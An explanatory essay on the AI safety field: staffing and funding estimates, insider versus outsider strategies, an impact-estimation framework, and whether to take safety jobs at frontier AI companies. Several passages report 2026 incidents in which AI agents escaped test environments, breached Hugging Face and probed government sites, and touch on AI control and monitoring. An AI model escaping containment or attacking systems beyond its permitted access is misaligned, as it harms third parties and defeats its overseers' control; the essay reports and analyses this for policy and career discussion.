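# AI Safety Inside and Outside Companies, and What Ordinary People Can Do

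## Who works on AI safety and what the disagreement is about

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes technical research, testing, security, law and policy. The harms include criminals using a model to plan a biological attack or break into computer networks, and a highly capable system pursuing goals its makers never intended. A handful of "frontier AI companies", including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general models. Most of their work is capabilities work, which mainly makes AI systems more powerful. They also employ some of the largest safety teams in the world, and much of the disagreement arises because the same companies do both kinds of work.

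People who want AI to be developed safely disagree about whether to focus their efforts inside AI companies, in independent organisations, or on politics and public pressure.

### What the work consists of

The best-known technical problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Some researchers develop new training methods for this. Others work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, to find out why it produces its outputs. Researchers in AI control assume that alignment may have failed and design monitoring and restrictions to limit the damage. Evaluators test whether a model can do dangerous things, and security staff protect it from theft and tampering.

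The non-technical work is just as varied. Policy researchers work out which rules would help, civil servants write and enforce them, and advocates try to persuade legislators and the public to support them. Others support all of these people by running organisations, training newcomers and handing out grants.

An incident in July 2026 involved several of these jobs. OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of a sealed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called in researchers from two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, as third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test a developer's models or audit its safety practices). According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises.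 OpenAI owned the systems and decided whom to let in, and philanthropists funded Redwood.

### How many people do it

The most detailed headcount comes from McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, who estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety work and 500 in non-technical work. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. Grouping the entries in McAleese's two tables by type of employer gives this split:

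| Type of employer | Technical | Non-technical | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | 90 | 20 | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (40), OpenAI (25) |
| Government bodies | 51 | 85 | UK AI Security Institute (75), European AI Office (50) |
| University groups | 131 | 53 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25) |
| Advocacy groups | 0 | 79 | Pause AI (20), The Future Society (18) |
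| Research nonprofits, think tanks, training programmes, funders and small firms | 332 | 252 | Centre for the Governance of AI (40), METR (31), Apart Research (30) |
| Total | 604 | 489 | |

The boundaries between the rows are a matter of judgement, and so are the numbers. McAleese calls the numbers intuitive guesses, based on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work. People who knew particular organisations soon offered corrections. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at over 40, where the technical table has 30. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, counted about 18 technical staff, where the table has 10. A member of the Leverhulme Centre thought its count of 25 was too high, because perhaps only a quarter of those people worked on the relevant topics.

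The errors probably do not cancel out. McAleese's revised estimates for past years were higher than the originals, and one commenter inferred that each new count finds people who had already been in the field for years. By that reasoning, the present figure would be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a change of method, since the newer model assigns each organisation its current staff for every year since its founding. That explains much of the inflation in the early years, but the count still leaves out academics who work on safety without calling it that, and organisations missing from the list.

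Chinese groups are the clearest gap in McAleese's technical table, which lists a single group at a Chinese university, with ten people. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Most of the research groups are in universities.

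A newer estimate for the companies is much larger. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, remarked that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, reports its estimate of about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had estimated 25, and two or three were at xAI. Hiring between the two estimates cannot account for a gap that wide, so Olson and McAleese must have defined "safety" very differently. McAleese tried to include only teams working full-time on advancing safety, judging partly by published research, whereas a broader definition might include people who filter harmful requests or enforce usage rules.

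The share of people in AI safety who work at frontier companies depends on whose estimate is used. It is a tenth on McAleese's figures, and a little over a quarter if Olson's number for those companies replaces McAleese's.

Nobody seems to have published a full count for 2026. If the growth rates McAleese fitted (21% a year for technical staff, about 30% for non-technical) held for another year, the total would now be near 1,400. Given the likely undercount and Olson's higher company figures, a reasonable guess is between 1,500 and 3,000 people. These figures exclude volunteers, such as students who run university groups or people who attend Pause AI protests, and no one has a good estimate of their number.

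### Who pays

Funding has grown much faster than staff. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which draws mainly on the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and training new people. The foundation expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Redwood Research, which has ten staff in McAleese's table, received a $36.6 million grant in November 2025.

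Safety funding from other donors is harder to add up. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff mention dozens of other funders they advise, some with billions to give. TNW reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, but that sum also covers causes such as disease prevention. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts Coefficient's own giving in 2026 at $2 billion, which also includes global health and animal welfare.

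The grant figures don't include spending by companies, which fund their safety teams from revenue and investment, or by governments, which fund their institutes from taxes. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor that the US and UK government institutes had struggled to keep staff.

Most philanthropic money for AI safety goes to research. Michael Dickens, who reviewed 77 organisations for the think tank Rethink Priorities, made a quick estimate that work to get safety proposals adopted receives less than a tenth as much.

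A growing share of the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies may soon come from the companies themselves, or at least from people who became rich by owning them. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out a tenth of that each year would provide about $37 billion for all causes. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. TNW points out that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for auditing AI companies, perhaps just when they most needed auditing. Grantees may also hesitate to criticise the source of their income. Berger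 defends the arrangement by arguing that philanthropy can move faster than government and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves.

### How the companies came to do safety work

The earliest AI safety organisations built no commercial products. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Their researchers worked mostly with mathematics and argument, because the systems they worried about did not exist. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024, the same year Yudkowsky's turned from technical research to advocacy.

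DeepMind opened in London in 2010. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he named AI as his number one risk for the century. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. They wanted to build general AI, expected it to be dangerous, and thought it better for people who took the danger seriously to build it.

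OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they worried that Google would otherwise control the technology alone. Its 2018 charter says that OpenAI had to be at the leading edge of capabilities to influence how advanced AI affects society, since advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. Three years later, a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. They made a similar argument, and added that dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, held at the time that the company should stay close to the state of the art without racing ahead of it. By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and it is now one of the leaders.

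The scientific reason has held up fairly well, because much safety research now consists of experiments on large models that few organisations can afford to train. The strategic reason is more doubtful, because each new company was meant to put careful people in the lead but also added another well-funded competitor. Some critics within the safety community say that safety-minded researchers sped up the technology they feared. Defenders answer that others would have built it anyway, with less care. Both claims depend on what would have happened otherwise, which is one reason the argument has lasted so long.

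### Two separate questions

The disagreement over the companies is mainly about where specialists should work. Someone who can do useful alignment research, secure a data centre or test a model for dangerous abilities could work at a frontier company, a nonprofit or a university, or in government. Those who favour the company argue that it offers access to the best models and a voice in decisions about them. Those against argue that a good employee also helps the company's capabilities work and reputation, and that there are limits to what employees can say or change. Both sides usually agree that the specialist's work is valuable somewhere.

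People also disagree about whether anyone else can make AI safer, such as a nurse who votes or a retired teacher with an hour a week and a little money to give, because they disagree about what limits safety. If the limit is unsolved technical problems, a few thousand experts will decide the outcome, and the teacher can do little beyond donating to them. If it is political will, meaning the readiness of those who make and enforce rules to make sacrifices to reduce a risk, voters and constituents also help decide it.

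Answering one question does not settle the other. A person can believe that the best technical work happens inside Anthropic and also that Anthropic will behave better under laws that only public pressure can produce. A person can also distrust the companies and think that writing to legislators is useless. The usual terms, "insider strategy" and "outsider strategy", blur the distinction between the two questions. People following an insider strategy seek change through a position or trusted relationship within a company or government, while those following an outsider strategy use campaigns, protests, boycotts and votes. Specialists can follow either strategy, but most other people can follow only the outsider one.

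### What the field's leaders think it lacks

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people working on risks to humanity's survival, surveyed those due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. They also estimated when there would be a 50% chance that AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033.

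The organisers then asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to make an authoritarian state permanent, scored highest at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on it. Takeover by misaligned AI, the field's original concern, scored −0.14. Nearly all of that negative lean came from respondents who expected such AI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more.

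Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15% of respondents. In memos written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that the field was shorter on talent than on money, which fits the contrast between its budgets and headcounts.

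These answers are about where the next dollar or recruit should go, so a respondent could rank technical research low and still think it the most important work, if it already has most of the money. Respondents may also have read the question about risks differently from one another. Those who imagined a fixed budget had to rate some risks lower to rate others higher, while the rest could ask for more of everything.

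The selection of respondents is a bigger problem. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, circulated memos in which prominent members of that group urged more attention to AI-enabled seizures of power, and then polled the readers. The critic guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had decided which memos got the most prominence. Even so, academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development may have been underrepresented. For comparison, a survey in autumn 2023 asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues a stricter question, about the full automation of human work. The middle half of their median dates ran from about 2045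 to beyond 2120.

The February survey is therefore decent evidence that one influential network thinks it has underinvested in politics, which is relevant to professionals deciding where to work next. The organisers did not ask whether a letter, a vote or a small donation from someone outside the field makes any difference.

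## How to estimate what one person adds

A letter to a legislator and a career in research look too different to compare. But both take time, and both slightly change the chance of something that matters, so one formula covers them:

Value per hour = (change in probability × value of the outcome − expected harm) ÷ hours spent

The outcome is a specific event, such as a legislature passing a law requiring outside safety tests. The change in probability is the chance of that event if the person acts, minus the chance if they don't. The value is how much better the world would be if the event happened. Expected harm is the size of each harm the act might cause, multiplied by its probability. For example, a safety researcher might speed up capabilities work, or a letter-writer might help pass a bad law. Hours include training and preparation. A donor can divide by dollars instead of hours.

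Different outcomes need a common unit. Suppose one point stands for a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of a global catastrophe from AI. A law that lowered that chance by a tenth of a percentage point would then be worth a million points. Someone more worried about fraud or job losses could count dollars or people affected. All the numbers in this comparison are invented:

| | One letter | One year in a safety job |
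|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A testing law passes | Companies adopt a better safety method |
| Change in probability | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Value of the outcome | 1,000,000 points | 200,000 points |
| Expected benefit | 1 point | 1,000 points |
| Expected harm | 0.1 points | 400 points |
| Hours | 1 | 2,000 |
| Net value per hour | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |

The letter adds more per hour than the job, but that isn't a reason to resign and write letters. A second letter from the same person adds much less than the first, so the rate of 0.9 points per hour lasts for about an hour, while the job adds 600 points over the year. Value per hour can decide between two activities only when they compete for the same hours, and the researcher can write the letter on a Saturday.

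The guess about the letter could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which makes a threefold difference meaningless. A better method is to give each input a low and a high value and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, you at least learn which input to investigate. Here the job's expected harm is worth investigating, because the job would do more harm than good if that figure were 1,100 points instead of 400.

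### Counterfactual impact

People often overestimate the change in probability because they count what they did and forget what would have happened anyway. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. In *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside to perform CPR. The bystander saves the patient's life but damages the spine. The paramedics would have achieved a full recovery, so the bystander's counterfactual impact is the spinal injury.

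The amount of money someone raises can also overstate what they add. Total charitable giving stays at a roughly constant share of the economy, so a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 has probably diverted most of it from other charities, and does good only if their own charity is more effective. The same test applies to an AI safety group that competes with others for the same few funders and recruits. But some contributions are larger than they look. 80,000 Hours points out that an assistant who saves a researcher an extra 10% of their time has about a tenth of the researcher's impact.

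### Replaceability

In a job, the main counterfactual question is who else would have done the work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the next-best candidate for a safety post would do work worth 100 points a year. The person hired is 20% better and does work worth 120. What the hire adds depends on what would have happened to the post and to the other candidate:

| Situation | Total with the hire | Total without | Added |
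|---|---|---|---|
| The other candidate would certainly have taken the post, and now does no safety work | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| There was an even chance that the post would have stayed empty | 120 | 50 | 70 |
| The other candidate would have taken the post, and now does safety work worth 60 elsewhere | 180 | 100 | 80 |

A shortage of people brings a post closer to the second case, and many leaders in AI safety think the field lacks talent more than money. The same calculation applies to the hire's next-best option. Someone who adds 70 points in this post but would have added 90 at a nonprofit has taken the less useful job.

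If the work is harmful, being good at it makes things worse. Say the next candidate for a job in dangerous capabilities work would do 100 points of harm, and an engineer who is 20% better would do 120. The engineer adds 20 points of harm even if the company would certainly have filled the post with someone else. If there was an even chance that the post would have stayed empty, the engineer adds 70.

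People considering such jobs sometimes argue that someone else would do the work anyway. 80,000 Hours once used a version of this argument as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It apologised for having presented the argument too simply in an later article, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). If a job appears to do a great deal of harm, the person who takes it may still do a lot of harm even if their true impact is only half of what it seems. There is also a moral objection, which the article illustrates by saying that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do so.

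The organisation applied this to AI in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It argued that a job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent. It added that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor.

That last claim is a little too strong, because an applicant can ask how long the post has been open and what the employer would do if they declined. But the remaining uncertainty weakens the excuse, which works only if a replacement is nearly certain and would be nearly as good. In the example, a 10% chance that the post would stay empty raises the engineer's added harm from 20 points to 30.

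### When most contributions change nothing

Letters and signatures don't replace one another the way employees do, but most of them make no difference. Suppose a committee chair will hold a hearing once enough letters arrive. Nobody outside the office knows how many are enough, and every number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely. As long as fewer than 1,000 other people write, each writer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending the letter that tips the decision. If the hearing is worth 5,000 points, each letter is worth 5 points on average. That may justify an hour's work, even though the letter will almost certainly change nothing.

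The average is a poor guide when the result is no longer in doubt. Another letter adds nothing once 2,000 have arrived, or if the chair has already promised colleagues to block the hearing. For the same reason, the chance that one vote decides an election depends on how close the race is. A letter adds the most when the decision is open and few people have written. Experiments on letters to legislators can replace some of the guesswork about how much a letter adds.

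Thresholds also make it hard to divide the credit. If the chair needed 300 letters and exactly 300 people wrote, every letter was necessary for the hearing. Each writer can truthfully claim full credit for it, so their claims add up to 300 hearings. This doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to write, but a funder who adds up such claims will overpay. The funder should ask what would have happened without the whole campaign.

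### Acts that only one person can do

Someone who wants more alignment research done can do it or pay for it. A well-paid lawyer may achieve more by working an extra hour and donating the money than by spending that hour reading technical papers. But the lawyer cannot hire someone to cast a second vote for them, or to be another genuine constituent writing to a legislator or another genuine supporter at a protest. Where the law limits what each person may give to a candidate, the lawyer also cannot donate more than that limit.

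For work that others can do, a person should compare what they would get done in an hour with what an hour of their pay would buy. For acts that only they can do, they should compare doing the act with leaving it undone. Many of these acts are short enough to fit around a job, so a specialist has little reason to skip them on the grounds that research is more important. But nobody has time for every worthwhile petition and meeting, so the estimate still helps in choosing among them.

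### Does safety work settle at an equilibrium?

Kinds of work, as well as people, can be replaceable. According to a 2026 argument, the amount of safety work settles at an equilibrium, a level it tends to return to after being pushed up or down.

One reason is that companies have a commercial incentive to pay for safety, because dangerous products damage their brands and expose them to lawsuits and regulation. They keep spending until another dollar on safety earns no more than another dollar on capabilities. If a nonprofit then does the same kind of safety work for free, the companies need to buy less of it and can put the savings into capabilities. The nonprofit's counterfactual impact would be close to zero, or slightly negative. The same would be true of an employee doing safety work that the company would have paid someone else to do.

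The other reason is that visible failures draw attention. They alarm companies, governments and the public, who respond with more safety effort. As that effort prevents further failures, the alarm fades and the effort slackens. On this view, people who prevent small, visible failures also reduce the pressure for rules. The argument favours work that companies have little reason to fund and that doesn't hide warning signs, such as political advocacy, research on aligning far more capable systems, and ways to verify an international treaty. More drastically, it implies that companies should perhaps delay some monitoring and restrictions while their models are still too weak to take over.

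The commercial half is most convincing where a company would soon have done the same work. For example, OpenAI already had a reason to repair its test environment after its agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face in July. Auditing may become another example. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed. If a foundation pays for an audit the company would otherwise have bought, it mainly saves the company money. The audit may still be more independent, because an auditor paid by the company has a reason to please it.

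The commercial half of the argument is weaker elsewhere. Published safety research helps competitors as well as the company that paid for it, so companies left to themselves will produce too little. xAI, which Olson estimates has two or three safety staff, probably would not have produced much of the research it can now read for free. Free research can even increase safety spending, because cheaper safeguards are easier to justify. If an outsider solves a problem two years before a company would have, that removes two years of risk. The argument's supporters also accept that staff who care about catastrophe may do better work than commercial pressure alone would produce.

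### Do visible failures lead to rules?

The months after the Hugging Face attack offer a test of the other half. Policy was already tightening in June, when an executive order asked companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Congress responded to the July attack within days, with a House bill that proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

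Industry responded just as fast. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an open letter against banning models that anyone can download, followed by an alliance of dozens of companies led by Nvidia. Each side took the attack as evidence for the policy it already preferred. Safety advocates saw it as a warning about downloadable models, because users can sometimes remove their safeguards. Hugging Face drew the opposite lesson, because it had detected the intrusion with a downloadable Chinese model after a closed model refused to help.

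By September the Senate was negotiating a bipartisan bill, but the attack may not have been the main cause. People close to the talks said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated the negotiations, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026), Everett and Gold quoted Senator John Kennedy as saying that passing an AI bill before the midterm elections "would be impossible". He was promoting a narrower bill for a kill switch that companies would control. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month, the same reporters wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

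The White House chose an executive order and an accord with industry, and the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). By October, the administration was in effect licensing new models under an unpublished framework (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress, none of which had passed. They judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

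So the attack probably did increase the pressure for rules. Over the next four and a half months it helped produce promises, executive action and better bills, but no federal law on frontier AI. Companies may also offset advocacy by lobbying more, although that costs them money. And a law can achieve less than its supporters hoped. Econlib, an online economics library, cites estimates that US workplace-safety regulations reduced injuries by 2–4% at most, partly because the financial incentives were small. AI laws with stronger penalties might do better.

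Deliberately letting small failures happen is therefore a bad gamble. Suppose, with invented and rather generous numbers, that one more visible failure would raise the chance of the million-point testing law by one percentage point, which is worth 10,000 points. On the same scale, a global catastrophe counts as a loss of a billion points, so a 1 in 100,000 chance that the small failure grows into one cancels the benefit, even before counting the harm to the failure's immediate victims. Nobody can promise that the risk is lower than that, given that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days that their models had escaped.

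If the claim about visible failures is wrong, the victims suffer and no law gets passed. Even if it is right, there are safer ways to get the same attention. Researchers can provoke dangerous behaviour in a secure test and publish what happened, companies can disclose the failures they catch, and advocates can explain past incidents to legislators.

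## Taking a safety job inside an AI company

For a specialist who wants to work full time on AI safety, a job at a frontier company is often the best-paid option and the most disputed one. It helps to consider the role first, then the company, the alternatives, and the conditions under which they would leave. They should write down those conditions before the first day, because a large salary and new colleagues make it harder to think clearly about leaving afterwards.

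The fullest guide to this decision is a review by 80,000 Hours, which draws on three surveys of people it regards as experts. 80,000 Hours concludes that "it's complicated". A job at an AI company may be the most useful one available to some people, but other jobs at the same company may do great harm. 80,000 Hours last revised the review substantially in August 2024, and parts of it are out of date.

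### What a company can offer

The main attraction of a safety job inside an AI company is access to unreleased models. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Employees can study these models long before outsiders can, and the gap may widen, because people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

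Employees get more computing power than most nonprofits can afford, and they hear about problems the company has not announced. Those who test a model before release, or who write the policy on when the company may release it, can influence decisions that outsiders learn about afterwards.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he thought the work suited his skills, and that he wanted to see firsthand an industry he had written about as an outsider. He wasn't sure that Anthropic was the best place for him, but thought it plausible enough to try it.

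Carlsmith also listed things that a frontier company is unusually well placed to do, such as publishing alignment research on the most capable models, sharing examples of dangerous behaviour with the public, and supporting regulation. But he distrusts any plan that relies on Anthropic doing these things even when they would cripple its business.

Applicants may have some influence before they start a job. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he reported, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. The only evidence is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, but applicants lose nothing by giving an honest reason for declining an offer.

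### The role

80,000 Hours favours jobs in technical safety research, information security, some kinds of governance research, and designing the rules for releasing models. It advises readers to avoid most other jobs, including sales, marketing, fundraising and research on larger models, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want the whole company to succeed. Those jobs mainly help the company build powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe.

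You can't tell from a job title whether the work makes models safer or more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as an alignment technique, but it also made models more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that experts disagree sharply about which research does. Candidates can ask interviewers whether managers judge the team by how capable the models become or by how well they behave.

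The 2024 advice is least reliable on training methods. In 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that work done after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, was less likely to speed up dangerous AI than building bigger models. Mills now describes reinforcement learning, a method used after pretraining in which models learn by trial and error to earn rewards, as one of the techniques behind the latest rapid gains. It is also dangerous because models learn to cheat to get the reward. A job in reinforcement learning could therefore be one of the best safety jobs in the company or one of the worst.

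Some people take a capabilities job first and plan to move to safety later. One anonymous adviser to 80,000 Hours defended this by arguing that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the field's effort, while the experience might produce a future leader in safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to excuse unethical work. Most conference authors have also never worked on a frontier model, so an engineer who joins one of the few teams that build them adds much more than a six-thousandth.

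Applicants should check that the job they accept is the one they applied for. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging candidates for safety roles to try out for other roles.

### The company

80,000 Hours thinks it is much better to join a company that acknowledges catastrophic risks and has teams working on them. It warns that managers will mostly be sincere about the good their company does, but that this belief is partly why they work there. A company's money and contracts are better evidence than its statements.

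An applicant should also find out who can overrule the chief executive, and whether that power works in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman in autumn 2023, but employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and he then replaced the board.

Some people would refuse to work for any frontier company because they think all of them make the world more dangerous. Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he thinks advanced AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic itself could be the cause, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He joined because he expects others to go ahead regardless and feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, though he concedes that this comparison must allow for what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing.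 He also argues that a job inside a harmful company can be good if the person in it pushes in a different direction from the rest of the company.

One reader replied that Carlsmith had written a full justification for not taking the job and then taken it. The reader thought Carlsmith could do more by working for an international treaty. They disagree less about the danger than about whether anyone can restrain the companies from outside in time. Carlsmith supports such restraint but doesn't want to rely on it alone. If it fails, someone will need to know how to make the systems safer, and if it succeeds, the extra time will be more useful to people who have already made progress on the problem.

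### Ten people on the inside

80,000 Hours' advice to choose a responsible company has the awkward effect of sending safety staff to the companies that already have the most. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that too much planning assumed a responsible developer with a comfortable lead. He thought it quite likely that at least one leading company would be in a hurry, do little about the risk of misaligned AI beyond talking about it, and have perhaps ten employees who were seriously worried.

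In Shlegeris's scenario, these ten have some freedom because the company, like many start-ups, lets people work independently. But they have little political capital, and they keep their jobs only while it is easier for the company to tolerate them than to fire them. Their safety measures must therefore use few resources and create almost no work for anyone else, or other teams will get them removed. Shlegeris imagined the group having 3% of the company's computing power. Even so, he thought that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk, and that worried people outside the company, who are more numerous, should prepare research for them to use.

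Other researchers thought this was too optimistic. One, drawing on experience at Google, replied that almost every useful safety measure disturbs other people's work, since even getting the necessary information means bothering someone. The same commenter estimated that the group, ten of a thousand staff, would get only about 0.3% of the computing power because the company would value their work less than other research, but thought they could still do useful work with it. Others suggested that the company might stop hiring people worried about safety, or move its most dangerous project to a small trusted circle. Both sides broadly agreed that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve little; some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

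OpenAI's "superalignment" team is a discouraging precedent. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly never gave it that much. Several senior members resigned in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI dissolved the team. If a company can break a public promise, 3% seems optimistic for a group that its leaders merely tolerate.

Shlegeris's argument still matters for choosing an employer. He usually advises people not to quit a company that has very few safety staff. He thinks an extra person makes much less difference to safeguards at Anthropic, where many colleagues would try to put them in place anyway. By that reasoning, one more safety employee might matter most at xAI, where Olson counted two or three.

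The two pieces of advice suit different people. A researcher who mainly publishes needs an employer that will provide computing power and allow publication, which favours the more responsible companies. Someone who is good at getting small changes past indifferent managers may do more at a careless company. But that job would be unpleasant and could easily achieve nothing, so I expect few people to be right for it.

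### What safety staff have changed

Safety policies have spread from one company to another. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. 80,000 Hours believes this policy influenced OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which followed within about a year. So the people who wrote Anthropic's policy probably changed practice at two rivals, which few outsiders have done.

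A company can also weaken such a policy. By November 2025, critics had accused Anthropic of failing to define certain warning-sign tests by the time it trained models that needed its third level of safeguards. They also objected that it had narrowed its rules against theft so that they no longer covered employees with access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Carlsmith had not examined the details and thought the changes might have been reasonable. But he thought they showed the limits of voluntary policies, especially as competition grows, because a company can revise such policies by following its own procedure.

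In 2026 companies went further and paused some training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic for several weeks after incidents of its own. Some people in the industry credited an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, but the incidents alone might have been enough, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Anthropic had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the incidents became public.

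The pauses did not fix the problem. OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test environment again in September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the improvements OpenAI made after the first attack were insufficient. The company stopped training again and expected to need more pauses, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

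Many employees still doubt that their leaders will hold back when it matters. Several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and researchers feared that their leaders would put profit first. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Safety staff have won resources and time, but the largest concessions came after public failures, so an applicant may not be able to win the same concessions by argument alone.

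### What one company can do alone

Anthropic's latest delay is a better test because no new incident forced it. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut earlier that month. The delay therefore risked disappointing new shareholders.

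Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so much smaller than six weeks largely because Anthropic's other research continues, so better methods discovered in December can go into the AI model that starts training in January.

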